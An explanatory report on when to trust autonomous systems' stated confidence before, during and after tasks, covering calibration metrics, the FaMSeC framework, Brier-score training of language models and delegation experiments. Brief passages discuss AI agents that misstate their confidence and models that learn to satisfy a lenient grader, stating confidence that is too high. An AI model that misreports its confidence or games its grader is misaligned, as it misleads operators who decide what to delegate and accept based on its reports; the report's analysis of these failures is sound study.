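# When to trust an autonomous system's stated confidence: reports before, during and after a task

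## What does it mean to trust a system's stated confidence by the right amount?

Robots, decision aids and AI agents can report how likely they are to complete a task. This report is the system's *stated confidence*, or self-report, and may be a percentage, a word such as "likely" or a coloured bar on a screen. It goes to the *operator*, the person who assigns the task, supervises the system or accepts its result. The operator need not be an expert in how the system works, but needs to know when a report should change what they do.

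*Can You Do This?* (Frasca, Krause and colleagues, 2020) opens with an imagined case. An operator is working with a team of humans and robots to search a disaster zone for wounded people. She knows that one of the robots can search buildings and avoid obstacles, but not whether it will get through the rubble into a particular, partly collapsed building. She asks, and the robot answers that it has found an open path, so she sends it in. Inside, it reports that a door will not open and that it probably cannot break the door down, so she tells it to look for a hole in the wall. It finds one, enters the room and reports that nobody is there.

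At each point the operator acts on the robot's account of its abilities or its work, and she can trust that account too much or too little. If she believes an inaccurate report, she may lose the robot in the rubble, or leave a wounded person in a room she thinks is empty. If she disbelieves an accurate one, she may send people across unstable ground when the robot would have got through.

She could try to judge the robot herself, as a foreman judges a new worker. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, argue that this skill transfers poorly to machines. People judge each other's competence quickly and fairly well, but machines succeed and fail in different ways than people do, so one good performance is weak evidence of how a machine will do on the next task. Many operators also get little time to learn. Conlon, Acharya and colleagues (2025),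 in *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system*, give the example of the Raven, a small military drone whose operators need only ten days of training. After that training, they may still have a poor idea of how the aircraft handles bad weather.

### Trust and reliance

*Trust* is the operator's willingness to depend on the system for a task. *Reliance* is her behaviour when she delegates the task, refrains from stepping in, or accepts a result unchecked. Israelsen and Ahmed (2018) make the same distinction in *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*, a survey of ways machines can influence trust. They treat trust as a psychological state that may lead to behaviours such as accepting a plan the machine has produced, asking for another one, or switching the autonomy off and driving by remote control.

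Users' reported trust in a system doesn't always match their behaviour. The survey cites an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which feedback about a system's performance tended to raise users' reported trust without a matching change in behaviour. Israelsen and Ahmed conclude that designers should aim to influence behaviour, which an observer can measure, and be wary of aiming at trust, which an observer can only infer. I think this is partly right, but behaviour also depends on things other than trust, so a record of choices can mislead when used alone, as questionnaires can. An operator with no other way into a building will send the robot even if she distrusts it, while one with a rescue crew available may hold back a robot she trusts.

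Trust also has sources that a report about a single task won't change much. The survey's list includes a person's general disposition to depend on machines and a belief that regulations are in place to make things go well. A self-report mainly affects the operator's beliefs about how competent and predictable this system is.

The survey takes two terms for misplaced reliance from Parasuraman and Riley's work on automation. *Misuse* is relying on the system too much, and *disuse* is relying on it too little. (A third term, *abuse*, covers deploying a system in a setting where it shouldn't be used.) Whether a given amount of reliance is too much or too little depends on how often the system would succeed. Keeping the robot out of every building is disuse if it would have got into nine out of ten, but sensible if it would have got into only one.

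*Trust calibration* is the match between how much the operator trusts the system and how well the system performs. Trust in the system differs from trust in its reports, most clearly when the reported confidence is low. If a robot reports a 10% chance of getting through, and such reports have proved accurate, the operator should believe the report and keep the robot where it is.

### Two matches, and how each can fail

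A confidence report is useful only if its figures match the outcomes and the operator relies on them as much as their accuracy warrants.

Engineers have long checked whether a system's stated confidence matches outcomes. Israelsen and Ahmed (2022), in *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment*, use the Kalman filter as a comparison. This standard algorithm estimates quantities such as a vehicle's position from noisy sensor data, and computes how large the error in each estimate is likely to be. Engineers can test those error figures against simulations in which they know the true position, and against real sensor data. If the figures prove accurate, engineers can rely on them. Israelsen and Ahmed want to be able to test and rely on a robot's assessment of its fitness for a task in the same way. This is harder because the assessment has to cover the robot's models,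 its data and every approximation in its software.

No such test covers the operator's trust in the report. Suppose a robot reports 80% confidence and succeeds in 80% of those tasks, but the operator, who once saw it stuck in a doorway, treats 80% as 50% and sends people instead. This is disuse, even though the report is accurate. Now suppose the robot reports 80% but succeeds only half the time, and the operator accepts the figure. The result is misuse, although she has read the report correctly. A third operator has watched the same overconfident robot for weeks and has learned to treat 80% as about 50%. Her reliance may be right although the report is wrong. But if an engineer then corrects the robot's figures without telling her, her habit of marking them down leads to disuse.

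### Measuring a report

Two imaginary robots, A and B, each try to enter the same ten buildings, and both get into the same five. They differ only in what they report beforehand.

| Building | Outcome | Robot A reports | Robot B reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | success | 80% | 95% |
| 2 | success | 80% | 95% |
| 3 | success | 80% | 95% |
| 4 | success | 80% | 95% |
| 5 | failure | 80% | 75% |
| 6 | success | 20% | 95% |
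| 7 | failure | 20% | 75% |
| 8 | failure | 20% | 75% |
| 9 | failure | 20% | 75% |
| 10 | failure | 20% | 75% |

A system's reports are *calibrated* when they match how often it succeeds, so that it completes about 80% of the tasks to which it gives 80%. Robot A gave 80% to five buildings and got into four, then gave 20% to five and got into one, so its reports are exactly calibrated. Robot B's average report is 85%, but its *base rate*, the share of all tasks of this kind that it completes, is 50%. *Overconfidence* is the average report minus the base rate, here 35 percentage points.

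*Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures the mismatch as a single number. After sorting tasks into groups with similar reports, one finds the gap between average stated confidence and actual success rate in each group, then averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Robot A has an ECE of 0. Robot B has a gap of 0.05 in its 95% group and 0.75 in its 75% group. The groups are the same size, so its ECE is 0.40.

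*Discrimination* is how well the reports separate tasks that will succeed from tasks that will fail. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher report than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Five successes and five failures make 25 pairs. Robot B gave the success a higher figure than the failure in all 25, so it scores 1. Robot A did so in 16 pairs, tied in 8 and reversed the order in 1, which comes to 20 out of 25, or 0.80.

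The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. Robot A was off by 0.2 on eight buildings and by 0.8 on two, which gives 0.16. Robot B gets 0.28. A robot that reported 50% every time would get 0.25 and so beat robot B, for all robot B's perfect sorting. The reason is that the Brier score mixes the two qualities. When every report within a group is identical, it splits into three terms:

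Brier score = (average squared calibration gap) − (average squared distance of each group's success rate from the base rate) + (base rate × (1 − base rate))

Both averages weight each group by its size. The terms are 0 − 0.09 + 0.25 for robot A and 0.2825 − 0.25 + 0.25 for robot B. Robot B gets the full 0.25 reduction for separating the tasks, but its inflated figures add slightly more than that, 0.2825. The last term depends only on how hard the tasks are, so Brier scores from different sets of tasks can't be compared directly.

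Which robot is better for the operator depends on whether she knows how its past reports turned out. If she takes the figures at face value and sends a robot whenever it reports better than even odds, robot A makes five attempts and succeeds in four, while robot B makes all ten and fails in five. But if she has noticed that robot B always fails when it reports 75%, she can send it only when it reports 95%, and every attempt will succeed. Robot A's reports don't allow this. An engineer could also relabel robot B's 75% as 0% for her. Past results can therefore be used to correct poor calibration, provided that the pattern holds in the next disaster zone, but relabelling can't correct poor discrimination, because tasks that got the same figure will still share a figure afterwards.

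The extreme case is a robot that reports 35% before every entry and, over 100 buildings, gets into 35. It is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0 and no overconfidence, but its AUROC is 0.5. If an operator can send it to only ten of the buildings, its reports won't help her choose which ten, and she will get three or four successes on average. The first report has some value because it may lead her to bring a different robot or keep a crew in reserve, but later reports add nothing. If a developer publishes only a calibration figure, the system may be like this one.

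Ten tasks are enough to do the calculation but far too few to judge whether a robot's stated confidence is accurate. A robot whose true chance of success is 80% will succeed in exactly four of five attempts only about 41% of the time, and in three or fewer about 26% of the time, so an operator who sees three successes out of five learns very little about whether a stated 80% is accurate.

### Before, during and after the task

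The operator in the rubble got reports before, during and after the task. Frasca and colleagues call these three kinds of self-assessment *a priori*, *in situ* and *a posteriori*, and credit the division to a programme announcement by the US Office of Naval Research. The same office sponsored a programme across several universities to develop robots that can assess themselves, as the CMU Robotics Institute reported in *Autonomous systems need to predict, monitor, judge their own performance* (2018).

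Each kind of report serves a different decision:

- A *before-task report* bears on whether to delegate. The operator can send the robot, send someone else or change the task, and a refusal has cost her nothing yet.
- An *in-task report* bears on whether to intervene. She can leave the robot alone, redirect it as she did at the jammed door, or take over.
- An *after-task report* bears on whether to accept the result. The robot has reported an empty room, and she can cross the room off her list or send somebody to look again.

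When a user decides whether to delegate a task, let the system continue or accept the result, how sure the system must be depends on how much harm a failure would do her, compared with the effort and expense of checking the work or doing it another way.

Later reports draw on more evidence, but they are not necessarily more useful, because the operator has fewer options by then. Israelsen and colleagues note that a before-task assessment in their framework has to rely on simulated performance, while assessments made during or after the task can compare what the system expected with what happened. But the operator can save the robot only if an accurate warning arrives early enough, ideally before the robot enters. After the task, a warning can only keep her from acting on a bad result, which still matters a great deal if the result is "nobody is there".

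The event that the figure describes also changes. Before the task, it is the chance that the robot will succeed. During the task, it should be the chance that the robot will still succeed given what has happened so far. After the task, it could be about either the work just finished or the next attempt, which are easy to confuse. Frasca and colleagues demonstrated their system on a Nao, a small humanoid robot, which they asked to dance. Beforehand, it reported a success probability of 0.9. When paused halfway, it could name its previous, current and next steps, but the software would still have computed the probability over the whole dance, including the finished steps, and so returned 0.9 again. After the dance, the robot reported 0.91667. This is a forecast for the next dance, updated by one success, whereas an operator deciding whether to accept a result needs the chance that the finished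 work is correct. The demonstration was a proof of concept on a single robot, and the team did not test whether the reports improved anyone's decisions.

### Machine self-confidence

Roboticists call a system's estimate of itself *machine self-confidence*. Israelsen and colleagues credit the original idea to Hutchins, Cummings, Draper and Hughes, who proposed in 2015 that an autonomous system should display the boundaries of its competence. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held a symposium on the subject the same year. Its proceedings, *Self-Confidence in Autonomous Systems*, include papers on robots that pick parts out of bins, adaptive flight control and language understanding.

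Later work uses a fuller definition than "chance of success". *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2018), following earlier papers, defines self-confidence as an agent's perceived ability to achieve assigned goals, within a defined region of autonomous behaviour, after accounting for uncertainties in its knowledge of the world, in its own state, and in its reasoning and execution. "Perceived" is a term borrowed from psychology and here means computed. The last item, uncertainty in reasoning and execution, matters most. Suppose a robot plans a route using a floor plan drawn before the building collapsed and calculates a 95% chance of getting through. The calculation may be faultless, but the floor plan no longer matches the building, so a proper self-assessment should be much lower. Conlon and colleagues connect the requirement that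 a system assess how well its own models suit the task to Hutchins's team and to a 2016 paper by Sweet, Ahmed, Kuter and Miller, *Towards Self-Confidence in Autonomous Systems*.

A score of this kind need not be a probability. Israelsen and colleagues use a scale from −1 (complete lack of confidence) to +1 (complete confidence). One can still compute an AUROC for such scores, because it depends only on their order. Calibration has no meaning for them until someone works out how often tasks with a given score, such as +0.6, succeed.

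The 2015 proposal was also limited in practice because human experts had to judge where and when a system's capabilities would break down and enter those judgements by hand. Israelsen and Ahmed point out that this means assigning a value in advance to every situation the system might meet. In their own approach, the system computes its confidence from information it already has from setting up and solving the task.

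## How does a system work out its own chance of success?

An autonomous system can estimate its own chance of success in four main ways. It can use limits that engineers wrote down in advance, simulate the task, or reuse the probabilities that a classifier attaches to its labels. If it runs on a language model, it can also write a probability as part of its answer. Each method rests on an assumption, and when that assumption fails, the operator may still see the same confident figure.

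### Limits that experts write down

The 2015 proposal by Hutchins and colleagues uses the sensing-optimization/verification-action model, which covers a system's work from sensing its surroundings, through choosing and checking a plan, to acting on it. Experts enter confidence values, which a display shows to the operator. For example, an engineer who knows that a search robot's laser scanner registers dust as walls might enter low confidence in sensing whenever the dust is thick.

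The robot may have no means of working this out for itself, so the expert's entry is valuable. But the method assumes that the experts have foreseen the conditions the robot will meet. Ten conditions that can each be present or absent make 1,024 combinations. An expert who fills in only one entry per condition is assuming that the conditions don't interact, but they often do. A robot with a camera and a laser scanner may be able to rely on the camera in dust and the scanner in the dark, but neither works when it is both dusty and dark.

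Engineers can instead use assumption-alignment tracking, in which they list the assumptions behind the robot's design and software checks during the task whether each one still holds. Israelsen and colleagues object that a sophisticated system depends on so many assumptions that checking them could take more computing than making the decisions. They add that designers can't know in advance which assumptions will matter, and that a false assumption may change the chance of success without determining whether the robot succeeds.

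### Simulating the task

Factorized Machine Self-Confidence (FaMSeC), a framework by Israelsen, Ahmed and their colleagues, replaces most of the experts' entries with calculations. Their running example is a driverless truck that delivers doughnuts across a network of roads while a motorcycle gang tries to intercept it. The operator is a dispatcher who doesn't know how the truck's software works but can approve or cancel each delivery before it starts.

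The software treats the delivery as a *Markov decision process*, which describes a task by the situations that can arise (where the truck and the gang are), the actions open to the truck, the probability that each action leads to each next situation, and a reward for every step. The truck loses 100 points for each step on the road, loses 1,000 if the gang catches it and gains 1,000 for reaching its destination. A *solver* is a program that searches for a good *policy*, a rule that gives the truck an action for every situation.

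FaMSeC divides self-confidence into five factors:

| Factor | Question about the system | What would lower it for the truck |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with user intent | Did it translate the operator's wishes correctly? | An unclear instruction from the dispatcher |
| Model and data validity | Is its model close enough to the real world? | A model that divides roads and time too coarsely |
| Solver quality | Does its solver find good policies for this task? | A search that tries too few possible futures |
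| Outcome assessment | Will its policy lead to acceptable results? | An extra stop far from the destination |
| Historical performance | What do earlier attempts at similar tasks suggest? | Poor results on the same roads, or no earlier attempts |

A system can report the factors separately or combine them into one score. Israelsen and colleagues have worked out detailed calculations for outcome assessment and solver quality, but they offer mainly suggestions for the other factors. This is because a system can more easily measure how well a plan performs in its model than whether the model was the right one.

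### Outcome assessment, step by step

The truck's solver already calculates an average reward for its policy, but that average is a poor way to report the chance of success. Steady results can produce the same average as a mix of very good and very bad ones. The reward values are also partly arbitrary, because engineers adjust them until the truck drives well.

The truck therefore simulates the delivery many times under its chosen policy and records the total reward of each run. It compares each total with a threshold, the lowest total the operator would accept. A threshold of 0 means the truck must arrive within ten steps without being caught, because ten steps deduct the 1,000 points it gains for arriving.

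Two averages summarise the comparison. The *expected gain*, G, is the average amount by which runs exceed the threshold, counting runs below it as zero. The *expected shortfall*, S, is the average amount by which runs fall below it, counting runs above it as zero. (The papers call these the upper and lower partial moments.) The score is then:

outcome assessment = (G − S) / (G + S)

The score ranges from −1, when every run falls short of the threshold, to +1, when every run exceeds it. The general formula first raises G and S to a power k (here 1), which sets how sharply the score changes around zero.

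Suppose that in 60% of simulated runs the truck arrives after four steps, for a total of 1,000 − 400 = 600 points. In the other 40% the gang catches it after two steps, for a total of −1,000 − 200 = −1,200. With a threshold of 0:

- G = 0.6 × 600 = 360
- S = 0.4 × 1,200 = 480
- outcome assessment = (360 − 480) / (360 + 480) = −0.14

The truck succeeds more often than it fails, yet its score is negative because a capture loses twice as much as a delivery gains. If the dispatcher would accept a delivery in sixteen steps, the threshold drops to −600, while the truck, the roads and the gang stay the same. Successful runs then exceed the threshold by 1,200 and captures fall short by 600, so G is 720, S is 240 and the score rises to +0.5.

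An operator who reads −0.14 as a low probability of success will therefore misunderstand it. G − S equals the average reward minus the threshold, so a positive score means only that the average reward is above the threshold. The size of the score can mislead too, because a plan that nearly always meets the operator's threshold can score the same as one that almost never does. A plan with a 99% chance of beating the threshold by 1 point and a 1% chance of missing it by 33 scores +0.5. So does a plan with a 1% chance of beating it by 297 points and a 99% chance of missing it by 1. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity.

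A simpler version avoids it by counting only how many runs meet the threshold. If a share p of the runs meet it, the score is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. The truck in the example scores +0.2, which converts back to 60%. This version suits tasks that either succeed or fail, but it ignores how bad a failure would be.

Another version handles outcomes that are hard to put on one scale of points. The operator ranks them, for instance as captured (0), delivered late (1) and delivered on time (2), and chooses the lowest rank she would accept. If that is 1, the expected gain counts a late delivery once and an on-time delivery twice, while the shortfall counts each capture once. Ranking also helps when the points mix two goals. A truck that dodges the gang for a long time loses 100 points a step, so its ordinary score can be low even if it is very good at avoiding capture.

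In simulations by Israelsen and colleagues, outcome assessment scores were lower when the roads were more difficult. On a map where the truck couldn't avoid capture, the score indicated no chance of success. It was higher on a map with a few routes to the destination, and higher again on one with several escape routes. On another map, slightly more of the 10,000 runs ended in capture than in delivery. The score there was negative even though the truck was using the best possible policy, so the dispatcher would gain nothing by asking for a better plan.

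She can draw that conclusion only if the policy is the best one. McGinley and Ahmed note in *Toward Transparent Communication of Machine Self-Confidence for Uncertain Decision-Making* that outcome assessment assumes total confidence in every other factor: the truck has interpreted the order correctly, its model is right and its solver has worked properly. To show what happens when the last assumption fails, Israelsen and colleagues ran the truck on the map with several escape routes, using a policy that the solver hadn't finished working out. Every run ended below zero and the score was −1. That was an accurate forecast for the unfinished policy, but a dispatcher who saw it would probably blame the roads and cancel the delivery, when she could have given the solver more time.

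### Solver quality

In 2018, Israelsen and colleagues explained the difference between solver quality and outcome assessment by comparing the system to an athlete. A very able athlete (high solver quality) may know that her team is too far behind to win (low outcome assessment). A weak and naive athlete may expect to win, but nobody should rely on her forecast.

To measure solver quality, the system compares its own solver, the *candidate*, with a *trusted* solver that uses more time or computing power. Both produce a policy for the same task, and simulations give the spread of total rewards for each. The comparison has three ingredients: the difference d between the average rewards, the range r of rewards seen across many tasks, and the Hellinger distance H between the two spreads. H is 0 when the spreads are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all. The calculation is:

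q = ± √(d / r) × H

solver quality = 2 / (1 + e^(−5q))

q is positive if the candidate has the higher average and negative if the trusted solver does. A candidate scores 1 if it equals the trusted solver, near 0 if it is much worse and near 2 if it is much better. Dividing by r keeps a trivial difference from looking important. In an invented example from the papers, the same shortfall gives a score of 0.667 when rewards across tasks span 5 points, and 0.002 when they span 0.05.

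Both papers print q/5 where the version above has 5q. Dividing by 5 would keep the score between 0.90 and 1.10 for any q from −1 to 1, which doesn't fit the scores they report. The 2024 paper also prints the difference in averages the other way round, which would give the worse solver the higher score.

The truck's solver plans by searching possible futures, and its *search depth* is the number of moves it looks ahead. Israelsen and colleagues tested different depths on two road networks. With a depth of 7, the solver scored 0.99 on a network with 13 junctions and 0.37 on one with 45, because seven moves are enough to plan a trip across the small network but not the large one. An operator who had seen the truck do well on the small network would have no obvious reason to expect the drop.

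The two scores have different baselines, however, because the trusted solver looked 9 moves ahead on the small network and 25 on the large one. A score near 1 also doesn't mean that the truck will probably deliver the doughnuts, because the trusted solver may do badly too. Looking further ahead didn't always raise the score. On the large network, a solver that looked 1 move ahead scored 0.83, well above every solver tested at depths from 4 to 19. Israelsen and colleagues suggest that the solvers of intermediate depth detected enough danger to delay moving, and lost points while they waited.

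The trusted solver is usually too slow to run on a truck on the road, so the team ran it beforehand on 341 randomly generated road networks and trained two neural networks on the results. One predicts the solver's average reward on a new map, and the other predicts the uncertainty. The truck then compares its own simulated rewards with these predictions. This adds the assumption that new maps resemble the training maps. The formula also describes each spread of rewards only by its average and width, which is a rough fit for a truck whose runs tend to end in either a good delivery or a capture.

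A system can simulate a task only if it has a model that predicts what will happen next. Some systems learn a policy by trial and error without building such a model, and Israelsen and colleagues say their calculations are much harder to apply to these systems.

### Class probabilities

Robots and many other systems use classifiers, programs that sort an input into one of a fixed set of classes. A search robot's classifier might label each camera image as a doorway, a wall or a window. It usually attaches a probability to each label, so engineers get a confidence figure without extra work.

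The classifier first computes a raw score for each class. It then raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results, an operation called *softmax*. Scores of 4 for doorway, 1 for wall and 0 for window become probabilities of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%.

These figures always add up to 100%, whatever the camera is pointing at. If the robot faces a large mirror, the right answer is "none of these", but the classifier must still divide 100% among doorway, wall and window. Softmax also discards how well the image fits any of the classes. Subtracting 10 from every score in the example gives −6, −9 and −10, but doorway still gets 93.6%, because softmax uses only the differences between scores.

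The probabilities can be too high even for familiar images. Doubling the three scores to 8, 2 and 0 raises the probability of a doorway to 99.7%, but the label stays the same, so the classifier is more confident without being more accurate. The usual training method encourages this because the penalty grows as the probability given to the correct label falls. Once the classifier labels all its training images correctly, it can still reduce the penalty by inflating its scores. Engineers can correct the probabilities by dividing all the scores by a constant, which they choose so that the probabilities match how often the classifier is right on images kept out of training. The correction works only if new images resemble those.

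A class probability also covers only part of what the operator wants to know. Even if the robot is right about doorways 93.6% of the time, it still has to open the door and get through. If it manages that for 70% of real doorways, its chance of getting into the room that way is 0.936 × 0.7, or about 66%.

Language models also produce class probabilities, one at each step for every possible next word or piece of a word. But a model can word the same correct answer in many ways, and the probability is split among them, so a low probability for a particular sentence doesn't necessarily mean that the model is likely to be wrong. A sentence may also get a high probability only because its wording is common.

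### Probabilities that a language model states

A user can also ask the language model how likely its answer is to be correct. The model writes "80%" as it writes any other text, one piece at a time, and nothing in that process ensures that 80% of the answers given that rating are correct. The figure may only reflect how confident people tend to sound in similar passages of the model's training text.

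Developers often train models by *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts many problems and training makes highly rewarded responses more likely. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, it depends only on the answer, so stating an accurate probability doesn't increase it.

The Brier score can supply the missing incentive. Let p be the chance that the model's answer is correct, and q the probability that it states. The Brier penalty is (1 − q)² if the answer turns out to be correct and q² if it is wrong, so the average penalty is:

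p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on q. The term before it is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the average penalty is lowest when the model's stated confidence equals its true chance of being correct. If that chance is 70%, the average penalty is 0.21 for a stated confidence of 70%, 0.25 for 50% and 0.30 for 100%.

The squaring is essential. If the penalty were the plain distance between q and the outcome, the average penalty would be p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, which equals p + q(1 − 2p). When p is above one half, this falls as q rises, so a model with a 70% chance of being correct would get the lowest average penalty by stating 100%. A scoring rule is called *proper* if stating the true probability gives the best average score.

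Training on the Brier penalty alone can favor deliberately wrong answers. A model that gives an absurd answer and states 0% confidence receives no penalty, while an honest attempt with a 70% chance of success, stated as 70%, receives an average penalty of 0.21. Adding the ordinary reward of 1 for a correct answer fixes this. The average reward becomes p² − (q − p)², where p is the chance that the answer is correct and q is the stated confidence. The model still does best by stating q = p, which gives an average reward of p², so it also gains by making its answers more likely to be correct. The honest attempt now receives an average reward of 0.49, and the absurd answer receives 0.

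Damani and colleagues (2025) trained language models with this combined reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. The models reasoned about a question, answered it and then stated a numerical confidence. Calibration improved substantially with no loss of accuracy, both on the kinds of question used in training and on others. Ordinary training, which rewards only correct answers, made calibration worse. The method also did better than separate classifiers trained to rate confidence in finished answers. These results are good evidence that training can make stated probabilities more accurate for questions with checkable answers. Developers can apply the same reward to the outcome of a whole task with many steps, but these results don't guarantee that it will work there.

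The algebra shows which stated confidence gets the highest reward, but the model may not be able to find it. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being correct on half its questions and a 50% chance on the rest. If it can't tell the two kinds apart, it does best by stating 70% every time, for an average penalty of 0.21. If it can, stating 90% for the first kind and 50% for the second lowers the average penalty to 0.17. The reward therefore favours telling easier questions from harder ones as well as calibration, but to do this the model has to find some sign of difficulty in the question or in its own reasoning.

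This kind of training also relies on the answers being marked correctly. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are right, and the marking program passes all of those and half of the wrong ones. The program then passes 80% of the answers, and the model scores highest by stating 80% confidence. The model has learned to predict whether the program will pass an answer, so its stated confidence is 20 percentage points too high.

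The same caution applies to testing a robot's self-assessment. Israelsen and colleagues recommend the Brier score for checking outcome assessments, and describe earlier work that did so with real or simulated results. Real results are a much better test, because if the truck's own model generates the simulated deliveries, its forecasts can match them very closely even when the model is wrong about the roads.

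### Wrong models and misread instructions

Suppose the truck has to make four turns, and its model gives each one a 95% chance of going as planned. The truck simulates 10,000 deliveries and reports a success rate of about 81%, with a typical sampling error of less than half a percentage point. But it has been raining, and the designers didn't include wet roads in the model. Each turn now has only an 80% chance of going as planned, so the real chance of success is about 41%, and the truck would still report about 81% even if it ran a million simulations.

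The other methods are just as vulnerable. The experts may have left out wet roads, and a classifier trained on photographs of dry roads can give a high probability to the wrong label. A language model trained on past tasks to state accurate probabilities won't have learned from them to lower its estimate for rain if rain played no part in those tasks.

FaMSeC's factor for model and data validity addresses this problem in principle. The truck would compare its records of real deliveries with what its model predicted, and test whether the model could plausibly have produced them. It can't do this before its first delivery on a new network, when the dispatcher most needs to know. (Once it is moving, it can reassess itself when events surprise it, an approach that Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024), in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, developed because a before-task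 report soon goes stale in a changing environment.)

The factors can also be used to check one another. Outcome assessment is only as reliable as the solver, and both are only as reliable as the model, so a low score for the model should cast doubt on a high score for outcomes. Israelsen and colleagues consider this limited protection, since most of the data for every factor comes from the system's own version of the task. They compare the problem to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who are poor at something overrate themselves because they lack the knowledge to notice their mistakes.

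Experience from outside the model can help. In one example, high fuel prices lead the motorcycle gang to stop chasing trucks and instead ambush them in places that are hard to escape. The truck's model doesn't include this change in tactics, but another company's trucks may already have met the ambushes, and a system that used those trucks' records could lower its confidence.

A misread instruction is harder to catch, because the system can predict its own performance perfectly and still be doing the wrong task. Israelsen and colleagues divide the problem into correctness and coverage. Correctness is whether the system ranks outcomes as the operator would, for example by giving as much weight to avoiding capture as she does. Coverage is whether the system's description of the task includes everything that matters to her. If she expects the truck to obey speed limits but the description leaves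 out speed, no adjustment of the rewards can express that expectation. Israelsen and colleagues know of no current technique that can test for coverage.

Past results won't necessarily expose the mistake either. A truck that has misrecognized a spoken address will record a delivery to the wrong house as a success, and will report higher confidence next time. Likewise, a language model asked to add up last quarter's invoices may take the wrong three months, add them correctly and report 97% confidence. The 97% may be accurate for the sum it calculated, but the operator will take it as the chance that she has the total she asked for.

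## Does a report before the task help people decide what to delegate?

A before-task report is useful if it leads the user to make better choices than she would without it. *The Confidence Game* (2026), a study of AI agents that may misstate their confidence, uses a setting where the possible gain is easy to calculate. An agent has an 85% chance of success on easy tasks and a 15% chance on hard ones. The difficulty of a task is visible to the agent but not to the user.

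Suppose half the tasks are easy, and the agent succeeds at 85% of the easy tasks and 15% of the hard ones. The user would succeed at half of either kind by doing them herself. Without a report, she can expect a 50% success rate whether she delegates everything or nothing. If the agent reports its true chance of success before each task, she can delegate the easy tasks and keep the hard ones, which raises her expected success rate to 67.5%, the average of 85% and 50%. If the agent always reports 85% and she believes it, she will delegate everything, and her expected success rate will be 50% again.

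She also gets this information before the agent has started, when she can easily act on it and has no experience of her own to go by. But the calculation assumes that she gives the report the right weight and knows how well she would do the task herself. Experiments test whether people come close to meeting these two conditions.

### A robot on a dark map

In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) recruited 155 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each participant had to get a simulated robot across a grid to a goal. The robot drove itself in automatic mode, and the participant steered it in manual mode. Participants could switch modes at any time or abort the mission.

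Obstacles blocked the robot's path, and driving into a crater ended the task in failure. Debris had an effect only in automatic mode, where it pushed the robot into a neighbouring square. The map showed hazards near the robot and in places it had already explored but left the rest dark, so at the start participants couldn't see most of what lay ahead.

The robot's forecast came from 100 simulations of each task, which the software summarised as an outcome assessment and turned into one of five labels from "very bad" to "very good". Participants read it above the map in a sentence such as "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal". (The formula printed in the paper can only give scores on one side of zero, so the software must have used a different version.)

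Some participants got *informed* reports, which came from the simulations, while others got *random* reports, with a label picked by chance. Separately, some had a robot that followed its plan, and others had one that chose its moves at random half the time. The researchers didn't tell participants which kind of report or robot they had. Everyone also did a group of tasks with no report.

Participants began each task with 5 bonus points. They lost all 5 if the task failed, 3 if they aborted it, and 0.1 for every manual move. If the robot had a chance p of succeeding on its own, letting it drive was therefore worth 5p points on average, while aborting at the start left 2. A participant choosing between those two should have aborted when the robot's chance was below 40%. A report that lowered her estimate from 70% to 20% would have changed that choice, but one that raised it to 90% would not.

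### Fewer failures, more aborted missions

Teams failed less often with informed reports than with none, and participants aborted more missions. The difference was statistically significant, and Conlon and colleagues describe it as moderate in size, with a Cramér's V of 0.22. This measure runs from 0, when two things are unrelated, to 1, when one completely determines the other. For a comparison of two conditions and three outcomes, it is:

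V = √(χ² / n)

The paper gives a test statistic χ² of 19.8 for n = 904 tasks, which makes V about 0.15, an effect usually called small. The robot's driving ability had more than twice the effect, since V is 0.36 when the same calculation compares robots that followed their plan with robots that often moved at random.

The test was for a difference in how tasks divided among success, failure and abort, so it doesn't establish that more robots reached the goal. Aborted missions also rose, and a participant who aborts every time the robot reports "bad" will have fewer failures even if she has no more successes. Aborting was sensible under the bonus rules, but aborting a search for wounded people leaves a building unsearched. An operator running such a search would need to know how many of the aborted missions would have succeeded.

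Another weakness is that the test treated every task as independent, although each person did about eight. A careful participant is probably careful in all of them, and each participant had the same quality of robot throughout. A rough correction divides χ² by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tasks per person in each condition (here four) and ρ is the correlation between one person's outcomes. With a correlation of 0.2, χ² drops to 12.4 and the p-value is about 0.002. The result would stay significant at the usual 5% level unless the correlation reached about 0.77. The fall in failures is therefore probably real, though small.

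Accurate reports might have helped more. In the simulations, as the paper describes them, the robot always followed its plan, so even an "informed" report would have been too optimistic for participants whose robot moved at random half the time.

### Why trust hardly changed

The paper's abstract mentions small increases in self-reported trust. Participants rated the robot's capability and reliability after every four tasks, and both ratings were slightly higher with informed reports than with none. Neither difference was significant (p = 0.06 for capability and 0.25 for reliability). These p-values come from one-tailed tests, which check only for an increase. Two-tailed tests, which also check for a decrease, would double them to about 0.12 and 0.51.

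Even those figures may make the evidence look stronger than it is. At eight tasks each, 155 people would have filled in the questionnaire about 310 times. Yet the test comparing trust in good and bad robots had about 1,150 degrees of freedom, which requires more than 1,150 data points. If each rating entered the calculation four times, the test statistics are about twice as large as they should be. Halving them still leaves overwhelming evidence that people trusted the better robot more, but almost none that reports raised trust. (The tests also ignored the fact that the same people rated robots with and without reports. Comparing each person's own ratings would have been a more sensitive test.)

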